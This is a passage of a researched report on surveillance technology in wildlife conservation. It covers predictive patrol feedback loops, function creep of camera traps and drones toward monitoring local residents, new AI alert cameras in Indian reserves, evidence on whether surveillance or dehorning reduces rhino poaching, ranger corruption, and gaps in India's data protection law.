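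Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explained the mathematics in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They imagined an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the police go, and if the police find a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets almost all the patrols. They proposed counting only some of the crimes found in heavily patrolled places, which has a similar purpose to dividing snares found by days patrolled.

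Poaching differs from drug crime because a snare is physical evidence that a prejudiced ranger and a fair-minded one would both record if they found it. A record of a drug crime depends much more on whom an officer chose to stop and search. Patrols can also weaken the feedback loop by deterring poachers, which should reduce finds in heavily patrolled areas. But Lily Xu, who led the PAWS work, and colleagues found that patrols could push poachers into surrounding areas, so rangers may end up following them from one village's boundary to the next.

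Park data are worse than city police data in one respect. Burglary victims call the police wherever they live, so a city has some evidence that doesn't depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that including such reports weakened the loop but did not remove it. Snared animals can't make such reports, so almost everything in a park's records comes from places where rangers chose to go.

The comparison also becomes much closer when the records include trespassing, grazing or firewood collection. Like drug use, these are common minor offences that officers record mainly where they patrol, and whether they record one may depend on who the person is. Even when rangers find a snare, they can't tell from it who set it, and suspicion may fall on the nearest village.

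None of these studies documents rangers using a poaching predictor to target a community. That is only mildly reassuring, because none of them measured it. The field tests counted snares and other traces of poaching, not how often rangers stopped, searched or arrested residents. Near Murchison Falls, where villagers already accuse rangers of brutality, there is no evidence that a PAWS map led to any of the arrests. The planned trial there would be a good opportunity to record stops and complaints as well as snares.

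More patrols could also increase poaching. Laure Joanny, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, told Mongabay in 2020 that some people poach for food and others to protest against local rules. If residents set more snares because they resent the patrols, the map will correctly show more poaching, and the software will recommend even more patrols without accounting for that resentment.

### Villagers who patrol the same square

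Some villagers in north-east China are paid to patrol in a way that makes a feedback loop less likely. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* that each villager patrols a fixed square of two kilometres by two kilometres at least twice a week throughout the season, while professional rangers move between areas from week to week. A villager's square therefore gets regular visits whether or not anyone found a snare there last year, so a record of no snares is some evidence that there were few to find.

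Poachers can learn where villagers go on fixed patrols, and villagers are less experienced than rangers at finding snares. Wu and colleagues modelled how to combine villagers with rangers, whose movements are harder to predict, in a tiger habitat divided into 21 squares. They assumed that a poacher would study the patrols and then choose the most rewarding square.

Nobody knew how good either group was at stopping poachers, so the researchers tried 45 combinations of values. For every combination, the best plan moved effort from at least one square to at least one other. These plans improved the model's score for protecting wildlife by 26 to 153 per cent. The gains exist only in the model, although the researchers plan to work with the local forest bureau to change real patrols.

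In the model, a ranger costs three times as much to employ as a villager. The model allocates extra money to rangers first if rangers are 0.8 effective and villagers 0.2, but allocates all of it to villagers if the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. It leaves out what it is like to police one's neighbours. A local patroller may know who has a right to be in the forest, but may also be pressured to ignore a cousin's snares or report a rival's.

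Wu and colleagues want to measure how effective each group is by holding a contest in which people search for poaching tools hidden in known places. The contest could show how many snares a search misses, which ordinary patrol records can't.

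## Why do these tools spread from wildlife to people?

The usual explanation for how a camera bought to count tigers ends up helping to police villagers is mission creep, but writers often use the term loosely. Scholars tend to call it "function creep". In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) points out that hundreds of publications a year criticised function creep, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

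A system's proper activity is the job people expect it to do. A change is transformative if it gives the system a different job rather than more of the same work, and imperceptible if nobody notices it in time to argue about it. In a park, a new use of a system meets both conditions if it makes a real difference to people and began without a new decision that anyone could challenge.

Suppose a park uses cameras to count tigers. Creep happens if rangers, with no announcement, start checking the pictures for people with firewood, and a year later everyone treats this as part of the job. Doubling the number of cameras would not be creep, because the cameras would still only count tigers. It would also not be creep if the director announced at a public meeting that rangers will use the cameras to look for armed poachers too. That change is large, but residents know who made it and can object.

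Koops argues that function creep is a change in kind, even though it looks like steady growth. Kruger, for example, first used number-plate cameras to catch speeding drivers and later to look for stolen cars, which takes little more than an extra list of plates to check against. But unlike a speed check, which affects only drivers who break the limit, a searchable log covers everyone who passes.

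A change can also be obvious to some people and imperceptible to others. The officials who set up Kruger's shared control centre knew they were making a change, but a resident driving past a camera pole may know nothing about it. Residents who never hear about a decision can't object to it, just as if none had been made, so it shouldn't count as a fresh decision.

An online explainer, *Function creep*, suggests another way to check, by asking whether people would have accepted the new use when the system was launched. It is hard to imagine villagers around Corbett agreeing to tiger cameras if the forest department had told them that young men from the area could look through the pictures.

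### Four kinds of widening

A new use of stored pictures is the easiest change to miss. In at least 36 per cent of the projects in the 2017 survey, researchers used pictures of apparent offences even though they had not set out to photograph anyone. The cameras stayed where they were, so a passer-by would have seen no difference.

New people can also gain access to surveillance records. At Corbett, temporary workers caused harm by sharing the picture of the autistic woman with people who should never have seen it. Connecting a park's records to a police or army system would also widen access, but through an official agreement rather than a leak.

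Staff can also point the equipment at new targets, as the drone pilots at Corbett did when they flew over women carrying firewood. Rangers in Kenya's Maasai Mara reserve have three drones, and Xinhua's *Drones, cameras sharpen wildlife protection in Kenya's Maasai Mara* (2026) describes the drones finding a rhino nobody had seen for years, guiding elephants away from crops and following suspected poachers who run. The reserve also has cameras that can zoom in on distant vehicles and tourists, and speed cameras that a senior ranger credits with fewer accidents and fewer animals hit by cars. Most visitors would probably accept the speed cameras, so a new human target isn't proof of abuse, though it is a reason to ask who decided on it.

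Finally, surveillance can spread to places outside the boundary, as with the cameras near Kruger's Orpen Gate that cover both sides of a highway. Drones make this particularly easy, and managers may not be able to prevent it with geofencing, software that stops a drone from crossing a set line. Emma (2026), writing in *Help shape best-practice guidance on conservation technology* for a research team that studies misuse of this equipment, reported that geofencing was "no longer a viable mitigation option". The team had confirmed this with DJI, the Chinese company that makes the Maasai Mara's drones.

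### Why agencies widen them

Much of the pressure to use these tools on people comes from rules that treat everyday subsistence as crime. Where gathering firewood, grazing cattle or hunting for food is an offence, a ranger who acts on a picture of a villager is enforcing the rules, so using a wildlife camera this way hardly feels like a change. The magazine ZAM, which published another version of the investigation into Uganda and South Africa, argues that wildlife protection has turned hunting and fishing communities into "poachers" and therefore criminals. That claim is too broad to describe the armed gangs that kill rhinos, but it fits a villager who could go to prison for catching an antelope.

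Once an agency owns the equipment, a new use is also cheap. EarthRanger is free, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than 900 sites in 90 countries use it and that it makes data easy to share. *Exploring the opportunities and risks of aerial monitoring for biodiversity conservation* (Millner, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2023) reports that conservation drones typically cost between £400 and £15,000, but warns that the cost of processing and analysing the images mounts up quickly. That cost used to give people some accidental protection, because an agency would struggle to pick out the villagers in 100,000 unsorted pictures, but software that automatically finds people removes most of that protection.

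Donors also create pressure, but the evidence that they reward arrests is indirect. Ashwell Glasson, the South African researcher, told Ngwenya that donors had "pushed near-military-grade technology" since rhino poaching rose sharply in 2008. Schramski and colleagues cite a study by the geographers Francis Massé and Jared Margulies of the US Fish and Wildlife Service's spending against wildlife trafficking. The agency spent over $100 million between 2002 and 2018, more than 90 per cent of it on law enforcement and the management of protected areas.

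Managing a protected area involves much more than catching people, and the figure doesn't show that any donor tied its money to arrests. But an agency that reports to donors has a reason to count arrests, because they are easier to count than killings prevented.

Donors cannot be the whole explanation either. The United States ended much of its conservation funding in Uganda in 2025, yet the Ugandan government's budget requests for 2026/27 include about $3 million for a helicopter to help with patrols, wildlife surveillance, animal counts and rescues. That is as much as the government has set aside to compensate people harmed by wildlife.

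Security partners have their own reasons to want the data. Bashir Hangi, the Uganda Wildlife Authority's spokesperson, told ZAM that the army's presence helped stop rebel groups from using border parks as bases. An army with that concern will want to know about strangers in a park even if they pose no threat to wildlife.

Millner (2025) argues in *From surveillance to solidarity* that states increasingly use the borders of protected areas to control groups they consider "risky", including Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities. Uganda's joint operations alone are not enough to establish this.

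All these pressures have more effect when nobody wrote a rule at the start. Only about a quarter of the researchers in the 2017 survey had a procedure for pictures of people before the first such picture arrived. Without a rule, staff never have to stop and ask permission, so a large change can go unnoticed.

### Is it always mission creep?

Some writers doubt that creep is an exception. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so we should expect new uses. On this view, calling a new use creep wrongly suggests that somebody controlled the system to begin with.

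Kornweitz also argues that a possible use of a tool can cause harm before anyone uses it that way. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying information to the United States. The programme said Palantir had no access to personal data, but the workers still had reason to be afraid. The fear of driving to a land-rights meeting near Kruger similarly depends on what the plate log makes possible.

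Flexible design makes creep possible, but it doesn't explain why one team uses a detector to delete pictures of people and another uses it to alert rangers. Bøge and Lauritsen's *Reassembling surveillance creep* contrasts the view that surveillance spreads by its own logic with Dahl and Sætnan's theory that creep happens because users are creative. The second view fits the parks better. Even the woman at Corbett found a new use for a camera trap when she escaped her violent husband by standing in front of it.

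If creep explains the spread, later practice should differ from the purpose stated early on, without an open decision to change it. According to Kornweitz, Koops's remedy is for those responsible for a system to assess it regularly and discuss the effects of any creep. If its use has changed, they should argue openly that the change fits the system's purpose and, where necessary, make the change more acceptable.

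Limiting a surveillance system to its original purpose does little when that purpose was to watch people. SANParks bought the Meerkat radar to find people, and CMORE began as a border-security platform. Oluka and colleagues report that EarthRanger reached Uganda partly through an international programme called Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants, so law enforcement was probably part of the plan there too. Tender documents, launch announcements and the system's first alert settings would show whether an agency meant to watch people from the start. If it did, residents would need a say in whether the agency buys the system and where it may be used.

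Other harm comes from individuals misusing the system. The workers who shared the picture at Corbett weren't doing so for any forest department purpose, and one such abuse doesn't change what a system is supposed to be used for. To tell misuse from creep, an investigator would want to know who opened the picture, whether colleagues did similar things, and what their superiors did when they found out.

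If one worker copied a picture and was promptly dismissed, the remedy is to let fewer people see the pictures and to punish anyone who abuses them. But dismissing one person would not end a practice that several staff had followed for months with their managers' knowledge. Corbett may have had both problems, since its drone team regularly asked permission in some villages but not in others.

Paul Renaut of Survival International argues instead that the new equipment reinforces an old strategy of evicting Indigenous peoples. He told Schramski and colleagues that such evictions had gone on for decades with help from simpler tools, such as night-vision goggles.

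The history of the Batwa, an Indigenous people in Uganda, is consistent with this, although Renaut was not commenting on their case. Schramski and colleagues report that in 2013 armed rangers swept through traditional Batwa territory, burned homes and arrested people for trespassing. The wildlife authority began using EarthRanger in 2021, so the platform cannot have caused those evictions.

Researchers could test Renaut's explanation more widely by comparing how evictions and arrests changed in parks that received the equipment and in similar parks that never did. If the changes were similar in both groups, the policy would matter more than the tools. If arrests rose only where the equipment arrived, the tools would be more to blame, provided that those parks hadn't also hired more rangers. Where an old policy of eviction is the main cause, people need secure land rights and a real power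 to refuse resettlement, because blurring faces in photographs wouldn't stop rangers from burning their homes.

More than one explanation can apply to the same park, and the agencies hold most of the records that would show which ones do. The survey that Emma announced in May 2026 may help. Researchers from six institutions, including the University of Cambridge and the Zoological Society of London, are asking about direct experience of misuse and which safeguards fall short. They haven't announced any results on these questions. Because the survey is aimed at people who work with the equipment, it may reveal little about what villagers have experienced.

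### India's new AI cameras

AI makes people easier to find. It also leads agencies to make some of the important decisions earlier, when they buy or set up the system. Several Indian reserves installed or tested such systems in 2026.

The largest is in Rajasthan, in the north-west. The Pioneer's *Rajasthan to use AI surveillance system in wildlife sanctuaries* (2026) reported in June that the state had installed 56 surveillance systems and five drones in five protected areas, with another 15 systems due within about three months. Each system combines thermal and ordinary cameras with a range of up to eight kilometres in every direction. The software recognises species, vehicles and "other objects", and can identify individual tigers by their stripes.

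If a tiger heads for a settlement, forest officers and field staff get an alert on their phones. Forest officials also get an immediate alert about "any suspicious activity related to poaching".

Officials announced from the start that the system would look for poachers as well as tigers, so this isn't mission creep. The Pioneer doesn't mention number-plate reading, so there's no reason to assume that the software can identify a car's owner. But the system's use could expand considerably. The state's information technology department and a company called RajCOMP Info Services are paying for it and installing it, so organisations other than the forest department are involved from the beginning. The Pioneer doesn't say which of them keeps the recordings.

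Eight of the systems are in Jhalana Leopard Reserve, on the edge of Jaipur, the state capital. A camera with an eight-kilometre range could cover about 200 square kilometres if nothing blocked its view. Hills, trees and buildings will hide much of that area, but a camera near the boundary could still film many people who never enter the reserve. It is not clear whether the operators have to block out the city.

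Udanti-Sitanadi Tiger Reserve, in the central state of Chhattisgarh, is testing an alert system. *WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests AI cameras* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in November that forest officials would get an instant WhatsApp message whenever the system detected an animal or "suspicious human activity". The alerts could be useful outside policing, since early warning of an elephant can save a villager's life. The reserve has an elephant-tracking programme, which *Chhattisgarh Reserve's Innovative Conservation Initiative* (Choudhury, 2026) covered in July.

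No public definition of "suspicious" has been found for either system, and it matters who writes one. The software may recognise only that someone is there, while a manager chooses the places or hours in which any person triggers an alert. The British system Trap Tracker RT works much like this, with a watch-list that managers fill in themselves. If the two systems also work this way, "suspicious" could mean little more than "human". Changing one setting could then extend the alerts from a closed core to a buffer zone where villagers may gather wood, with no visible change to the camera.

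A developer could instead train the software to recognise guns or certain kinds of behaviour. The developer would then largely decide who counts as a suspect by choosing the example pictures, which forest staff might never see. Or the officer who opens the message might decide, like the one at Corbett who mistook two of the department's own workers for criminals.

It is also unclear which officials at Udanti-Sitanadi receive the messages. Each recipient can keep a WhatsApp message on a phone and forward it within seconds, so the reserve could not be sure of deleting every copy later. The picture from Corbett spread partly through WhatsApp. No published rules have emerged on who may see, share or keep pictures of people from the Rajasthan or Udanti-Sitanadi systems. Nobody has documented harm to residents from either system, and the one at Udanti-Sitanadi is still a trial.

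Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms if few of the people it checks are poachers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes this problem in the European Union's screening of air passengers. Even if the screening were 99.9 per cent accurate, it would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year.

Where an agency puts its cameras can matter more than how accurate its software is. Suppose 10,000 people pass the cameras in a forest's buffer zone in a month, and ten of them are poachers. Software that flags 90 per cent of poachers and 5 per cent of everyone else would send nine correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 50 would concern a poacher. If only 20 people passed the cameras in the forest's closed core, and ten were poachers, the same software would again send nine correct alerts,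 but probably no more than one false one.

The cameras at Similipal have continued to lead to arrests. OrissaPOST's *AI-enabled camera helps nab four poachers in Similipal Tiger Reserve* (2026) reported that staff arrested four alleged poachers in July after a camera detected them. Two weeks later, OrissaPOST's *500 more AI cams in STR for wildlife protection* (2026) reported that the forest department would install more than 500 additional AI cameras in "sensitive areas" of the reserve within three to four months.

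Debrigarh, a sanctuary in the same state, has expanded on a smaller scale. *Debrigarh strengthens tech-based conservation* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the sanctuary started with five camera traps linked to an AI surveillance tower in December 2025 and had 18 by October 2026. Kumar lists "human activity" among the things the network tracks.

Adding cameras isn't function creep if they are used for the purpose officials announced. But two villages remain inside Similipal's core. If "sensitive areas" include the paths around them, many of the people the new cameras photograph will be residents walking home.

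## Does the surveillance protect wildlife?

Surveillance clearly helps rangers find and arrest some poachers. There is much less evidence that it reduces animal deaths, and the best study so far could not detect such an effect. This makes the 500 extra cameras at Similipal harder to justify.

### The case for watching

*Landscape of fear* (Rademeyer, 2023) reports that Kruger covers 19,200 square kilometres and has about 400 field rangers. Even if all were on duty at once, each would have 48 square kilometres to protect. In 2015, officials recorded about 2,500 incursions by poachers and 137 armed encounters with them. The park's white rhino population fell from about 10,600 in 2011 to 2,600 in 2020.

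Rangers who rely on patrols alone may learn about a gang only when they find its footprints or a dead rhino. A camera or radar that detects people on their way in gives rangers a chance to arrive before a rhino dies. It also gives the early warning that Johan Jooste wanted to avoid unexpected gunfights. Between 150 and 200 suspected poachers died in shootings in Kruger from 2010 to 2015, and poaching has also led to the deaths of rangers and police officers. *Three rhino poaching suspects escape arrest at Kruger National Park* (Scott, 2026) describes a more recent shootout, in July, between rangers and four suspected poachers.

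Where poachers use snares, the problem is how many they set. *The rising tide of conservation technology* cites an estimate of 13 million snares in the protected areas of Cambodia, Vietnam and Laos at any one time, which is too many for any agency to find on foot.

These are good reasons to try surveillance. But a sensor saves an animal only if it detects the poacher, someone responds in time, and no other poacher takes the place of the one arrested.

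### What drones have achieved

A SANParks manager called an early drone test period in Kruger "very disappointing" because the drones had spotted no poachers, according to sUAS News' *Kruger Park, South Africa, stops anti-poaching drone experiment* (2017). Otto Werdmuller von Elgg, whose company took part in trials at the park, said in an older Pulitzer Center article that his pilots often had no rangers on the ground to follow up a sighting, and nobody to tell them where poachers might be.

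Drones did better in a field experiment at a Namibian reserve. *On the Effectiveness of UAS for Anti-Poaching in the African Arid Savanna* describes 118 trials in which people playing poachers tried to spot a drone while its operators tried to spot them. The trials produced 236 encounters, 198 of them in daylight. The daytime success rate depended on how the "poachers" hid, and reached 86 per cent at best. Because the experiment only measured whether a drone can find people in open, dry country, it couldn't show whether real poachers would stay away or kill fewer animals.

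Equipment has improved since the Kruger trial. Anti-poaching teams at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, a park in South Africa's KwaZulu-Natal province, now use drones with thermal cameras and AI to find armed poachers in the dark, according to Daily Maverick. However, no published trial seems to compare wildlife killings in similar areas with and without drones.

### Eleven reserves, eleven measures

The best evidence on cameras comes from *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025), which covers 11 reserves in and around Kruger from 2017 to 2023. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos in these reserves over that period. The reserves had installed 671 detection cameras and had more than 500 anti-poaching rangers at any given time. They spent about $74 million on protecting rhinos between 2017 and 2021.

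The researchers compared each reserve's poaching rate in each quarter with how intensively the reserve used 11 measures, including cameras, rangers, tracking dogs and dehorning. Dehorning means sedating a rhino and cutting off most of its horns, which leaves poachers much less to steal. The statistical model estimated each measure's effect while accounting for the others.

Dehorning every rhino on a reserve reduced poaching by about 75 per cent. If the model is right, the true reduction was probably between 57 and 87 per cent (the 95 per cent credible interval). The intervals for cameras and the other nine measures all included zero, so the researchers found no clear evidence that any of them reduced poaching.

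Cameras may still help. Kuiper and colleagues say the data may have been too sparse to detect a benefit. The reserves also hadn't introduced their measures as an experiment, so if managers put more cameras where poaching was getting worse, the cameras would look less effective than they were.

Dehorning had a fairer test because seven reserves each dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two, but at different times: two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. Poaching fell abruptly around those dates, by an estimated 78 per cent. Little else is likely to have changed at each reserve just then, and the researchers checked that the other measures hadn't. Reserves could test cameras similarly by switching on new networks at different times.

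Several of the researchers manage the reserves they studied, and another, the SANParks ecologist Sam Ferreira, had joined Johan Jooste in defending Kruger's militarised approach. Hostility to law enforcement is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the managers may have hoped dehorning would succeed, since most of them had tried it.

Dehorning has limits too. It leaves 5 to 15 centimetres of horn, and the rest grows back, so vets must repeat it about every 18 months. Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos during the study, nearly all of them in Kruger. The University of Cape Town's *UCT-led study finds dehorning rhinos reduces poaching* describes poaching for stumps and regrowth as a growing concern in 2024 and 2025. Some gangs may have moved to parks where rhinos still had horns. Kuiper and colleagues think poachers would probably keep coming for the stumps if they ran no risk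 of arrest, which is a reason to keep some surveillance even where dehorning works.

### More arrests, more snares

Law enforcement in the 11 reserves led to more than 700 arrests, and AI cameras detected many poachers. But Timothy Kuiper told the Mail & Guardian, "we failed to find evidence that those arrests translated into less future poaching".

Suppose, for example, that 100 gangs enter a park in a year and rangers catch ten of them. The park then installs cameras, and rangers catch 20 gangs the following year, so the annual report shows twice as many arrests. If 100 gangs came again, 80 got away instead of 90, which is progress. But if 120 came because syndicates recruited more people, 100 got away and the animals are worse off.

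Snare counts have the same weakness, because rangers find more snares when they search more. In Sumatra, patrols removed hundreds of snares and the authorities brought more criminal charges, yet poaching remained high and tigers continued to decline in some areas, according to Mongabay's *Sumatran tiger protection needs more patrols, tougher penalties, study finds* (2025). The PAWS field tests also counted snares rather than surviving animals.

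Convictions are an even less direct measure of whether wildlife is protected. Uganda's claimed success with EarthRanger evidence in court, for example, does not measure how many elephants poachers killed.

The share of the animal population killed is a better guide. It is imperfect because somebody has to find the carcasses, and better surveillance may help them find more. But a dead rhino is much harder to miss than a wire snare in long grass, and regular counts of living animals provide a check.

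### The rhino figures for 2025 and 2026

Poachers killed 352 rhinos in South Africa in 2025, down from 420 in 2024, according to SAnews' *Poaching declines by 16%* (2026). Two parks accounted for most of the killings in both years. Losses fell from 198 to 63 at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi but rose from 88 to 175 in Kruger, which has the radar, the number-plate cameras and the shared data platform.

We can't learn much about surveillance from either trend. Hluhluwe-iMfolozi added advanced cameras and sensors, and Save the Rhino's *352 rhinos illegally killed in South Africa in 2025* credits camera traps with part of the improvement. But the park also started dehorning its rhinos in 2024, gave polygraph tests to all its law-enforcement staff and worked more closely with nearby rhino owners. The provincial agency that runs the park called dehorning a "critical catalyst" and said that several measures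 had worked together, and nobody has separated their effects.

Kruger might have lost more rhinos without its equipment, and gangs driven away from Hluhluwe-iMfolozi may have caused some of the increase. Donovan Jooste of African Parks, which manages 24 protected areas, said in an interview that the contrast between the parks showed that criminal networks were "mobile, adaptive and quick to exploit weaknesses" (Ncube, 2026, *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection*). A reserve's cameras could therefore appear to work while poachers killed just as many rhinos elsewhere.

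Kruger lost 114 rhinos from January to August 2026, slightly fewer than the 123 it lost in the same months of 2025, according to *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026). National losses fell from 248 to 230, and those in KwaZulu-Natal from 67 to 29. South Africa had at least 15,096 rhinos at the end of 2025, 4.9 per cent more than a year earlier.

Rhino losses have also fallen in neighbouring Namibia, from 91 in 2024 to 43 in 2025 and 24 in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Namibian's *24 Rhinos Fall to Poachers* (2026). The environment minister credited the country's conservation strategies, but as in South Africa, the falling total doesn't show which of them worked.

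### When the watchers work for the poachers

A corrupt ranger can tell poachers where the cameras are and when patrols will be elsewhere. This is a serious problem in Kruger. The park's head ranger, Cathy Dreyer, told Rademeyer that it was "impossible" to enter the park to poach without inside help or information.

In October 2026, a court sentenced Rodney Landela, a former regional ranger in Kruger, and Kenneth Mochocho, a former animal health technician in the state veterinary service, to ten years in prison each for killing a white rhino in July 2016 (allAfrica's *Two Former Officials Sentenced for the Illegal Killing of a White Rhino* (2026)). Colleagues had once considered Landela the "crown prince" of Kruger's rangers. Kockott reports in *Bloodied boots and cartridge cases* (2026) that the conviction rested on forensic evidence. The case had been before the courts for about ten years,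 according to SAnews' *SANParks welcomes guilty verdict in decade-long rhino poaching case* (2026).

The number of other staff involved is harder to establish. Insiders told Rademeyer that up to 40 per cent of the park's law-enforcement staff might be helping poachers or be corrupt in some other way, and some put the figure at 70 per cent. These are guesses from a study with 15 mostly anonymous interviews, and they include crimes such as fuel theft. Fewer cases are documented, but investigators found payments from syndicates to at least 50 staff, and in one section of the park, 14 of the 20 rangers had links to poaching networks. National Geographic reported that the park dismissed 42 staff between 2009 and 2021 over alleged involvement in rhino poaching.

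More surveillance doesn't necessarily solve this. Ngwenya's *Poachers' partners* quotes an anonymous Kruger manager who asked what would happen if syndicates infiltrated the staff who operate the surveillance systems. He also said that poachers used disposable phones and ordinary text messages to avoid digital tracking. A syndicate would want to buy a live map of rangers and rhinos, and putting more information on one screen lets a single corrupt operator sell more of it.

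Agencies have responded by testing their own staff. The 11 reserves in the dehorning study carried out 5,562 polygraph tests and dismissed 129 people who had failed one. A failed test can suggest collusion but doesn't prove it, so some of those dismissed may have been innocent. Kruger's integrity plan, in place since 2023, covers testing and investigations as well as pay, careers and mental health.

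Pay may matter as much as testing. The manager told Ngwenya that rangers on low wages borrowed from loan sharks, who kept their identity documents or bank cards as security, and that some then helped syndicates so they could clear their debts and get the documents back. Those who refused could face threats to their families. Isaac Phaahla, the park's spokesperson, replied that rangers earned competitive wages and that the budget was limited. No study seems to have compared the effects of higher pay and more cameras on poaching.

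Honest staff also need working equipment and enough colleagues. *The rising tide of conservation technology* lists flat batteries, theft, fires, floods and poor networks among common problems. It also notes that an alert achieves little if no rangers are free to respond.

### What lost trust costs

Critics often argue that surveillance does wildlife more harm than good because residents who feel watched stop helping rangers. This is plausible, but data support only part of the argument.

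Residents' help is valuable. Linkie, Martyr and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Sumatran tigers* that patrols acting on tip-offs from local informants were more likely to find snares than routine patrols. If an agency loses its informants, cameras may not replace their tip-offs.

The evidence that surveillance drives informants away is much weaker. Rademeyer cites a 2021 study in which people living along Kruger's western boundary described heavy-handed police and anti-poaching operations against "random community members", which had worsened tensions with the park. But they were not describing cameras, and the study did not count tip-offs. The interviews from Nepal and Corbett show that people feared and resented cameras, but not how this affected the number of animals killed.

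An agency could test whether cameras reduce tips from residents by comparing the change in tips from villages where it installed cameras nearby with the change from similar villages where it didn't. Until somebody does this, no one can say whether the loss of trust harms wildlife more than the cameras help it. The harm to residents matters whether or not wildlife also suffers.

### Moving elephants off farms

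Some of the same equipment can protect animals with little or no surveillance of people. Elephants that eat crops can ruin a family's harvest, and farmers and rangers risk their lives chasing them away. In Tanzania, rangers had used chilli-laced firecrackers, fireworks and rifles, but they had to get close to the herd and had little control over where it ran.

*Unmanned aerial vehicles mitigate human–elephant conflict on the borders of Tanzanian Parks* (Hahn et al., 2017) tested drones as a way to keep elephants away from crops. After training in three four-day workshops, rangers flew drones at elephants 38 times. The elephants began to flee within a minute every time, and the rangers typically drove them more than a kilometre from the crops.

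The result is impressive, but the study had no comparison group, and elephants that flee may come back. Conservation Evidence's research assessment, *Use drones to deter crop damage by mammals to reduce human-wildlife conflict*, found only this study and rates the method's effectiveness as unknown.

A Tanzanian group called Kazi ya Tembo has since used drones on a much larger scale. It told Daily Maverick that it had moved elephants away from farms more than 1,600 times in a year. In one operation, its pilots helped guide more than 150 elephants nearly 70 kilometres back to a national park over five days and nights. Carel Verhoef, who leads the work, estimates that the method works on about 97 per cent of elephants. He stresses that the team has to be available whenever farmers call, because they won't trust a service that fails to come when they need it.

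Save the Elephants' *Drones an ally in the sky to help save elephants* reports that elephants soon learn to ignore a drone flown gently enough not to disturb them. That is useful for research, but if drones become a familiar sight, they could stop scaring elephants away from farms. A thermal camera over a farm at night will also pick up people, although the pilot has no need to record them.

Beehive fences can deter elephants without cameras. In a nine-year study in Kenya, elephants that approached small farms avoided fences with live hives up to 86 per cent of the time in peak crop seasons, and the farmers' incomes rose (University of Oxford, *New study confirms beehive fences are highly effective in reducing human-elephant conflict*, 2024).

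### What a proportionality test would ask

A measure passes a proportionality test if what it achieves outweighs the harm it does and nothing less intrusive would work as well. Agencies should measure the benefit of conservation surveillance by animals saved or injuries to people prevented, rather than by arrests. An agency that has no such figures should say so and describe how it will get them.

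Besides the money spent on equipment, surveillance burdens the women who stop singing in the forest, the drivers whose movements are logged and anyone caught up in an armed raid. Kuiper and colleagues point out that trying to arrest armed poachers in the field carries a high risk that a ranger or a poacher will die. Tourists and donors get much of the benefit of a protected rhino but bear almost none of these burdens.

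Surveillance must be compared with other methods that would work in the same place. Dehorning costs about $570 per operation and doesn't involve watching people, so a rhino reserve should consider it before buying more cameras to detect people. Dehorning can't help tigers, but a reserve that wants cameras only to count tigers doesn't need to keep pictures of people. A village troubled by elephants may need beehives or a drone team more than a camera tower.

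The case for surveillance can differ even within one park. Kruger's radar watches an area where few people have a lawful reason to walk at night, and dehorning alone has not stopped the poaching there, so the case for the radar is fairly strong even without proof that it saves rhinos. Cameras that log every car on a public highway are much harder to defend. No published evidence shows that they save rhinos, and the park can already read the plates of entering cars at its gates.

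## What do laws and courts require, and where do they leave gaps?

A proportionality test protects people only if somebody can make an agency apply it. India, South Africa and Uganda have data protection laws that cover public bodies as well as companies. But they make exceptions for preventing and investigating crime, and a park agency can describe much of its surveillance that way. None of the three countries appears to have a ruling in favour of someone whom a park agency photographed or tracked.

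### India's data law is mostly still to come

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers any digital data about an identifiable person, including a clear camera-trap picture of someone. It applies to the State as well as to companies, so forest departments will have duties under it.

Most of those duties don't apply yet. The sections that define terms and create a regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect in November 2025, according to Taxmann's *India’s DPDP Act and Rules 2025*. The main rules on notice and data security take effect 18 months later, as Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* reported. A summary by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, gives the date as 14 May 2027. On that timetable, nobody photographed at Corbett can use the Act against the forest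 department yet.

One change did take effect at once, a "much-resisted" amendment (The Hindu, 2025) to the Right to Information Act 2005, which lets people ask public bodies for records. Officials used to have to release personal information if a larger public interest justified it, but the amended clause exempts personal information without that condition. A separate clause still allows disclosure in the public interest, but a forest department can now more easily refuse to reveal, for example, which employees it disciplined over a leaked picture.

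From May 2027, a forest department will often not need a person's consent to use their picture. Section 7 of India's data protection act lets the State use personal data for any function it has under law, which probably includes counting tigers and patrolling a reserve. The act requires a notice only when somebody asks for consent, and it gives people a right to see their data only if they consented to its use. A department that relies on section 7 would have no duty under the act to put up a sign near a camera or to show people the pictures it has of them.

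Under Section 17, most of the remaining duties don't apply when a body uses data to prevent or detect an offence or any other breach of the law, such as gathering firewood where the rules forbid it. The central government can also exempt a whole state body on grounds such as security or public order. The section also lets state bodies keep data they no longer need, so the Act sets no deadline for a forest department to delete its pictures.

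Two provisions could still help people around Corbett. Under Section 17, even a body investigating crime must take reasonable security measures. Letting any junior worker open a memory card would be hard to defend as reasonable. The Act also exempts research and statistics, but only if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. A tiger survey could rely on this exemption, but would lose it if an official used one of its pictures to fine a villager.

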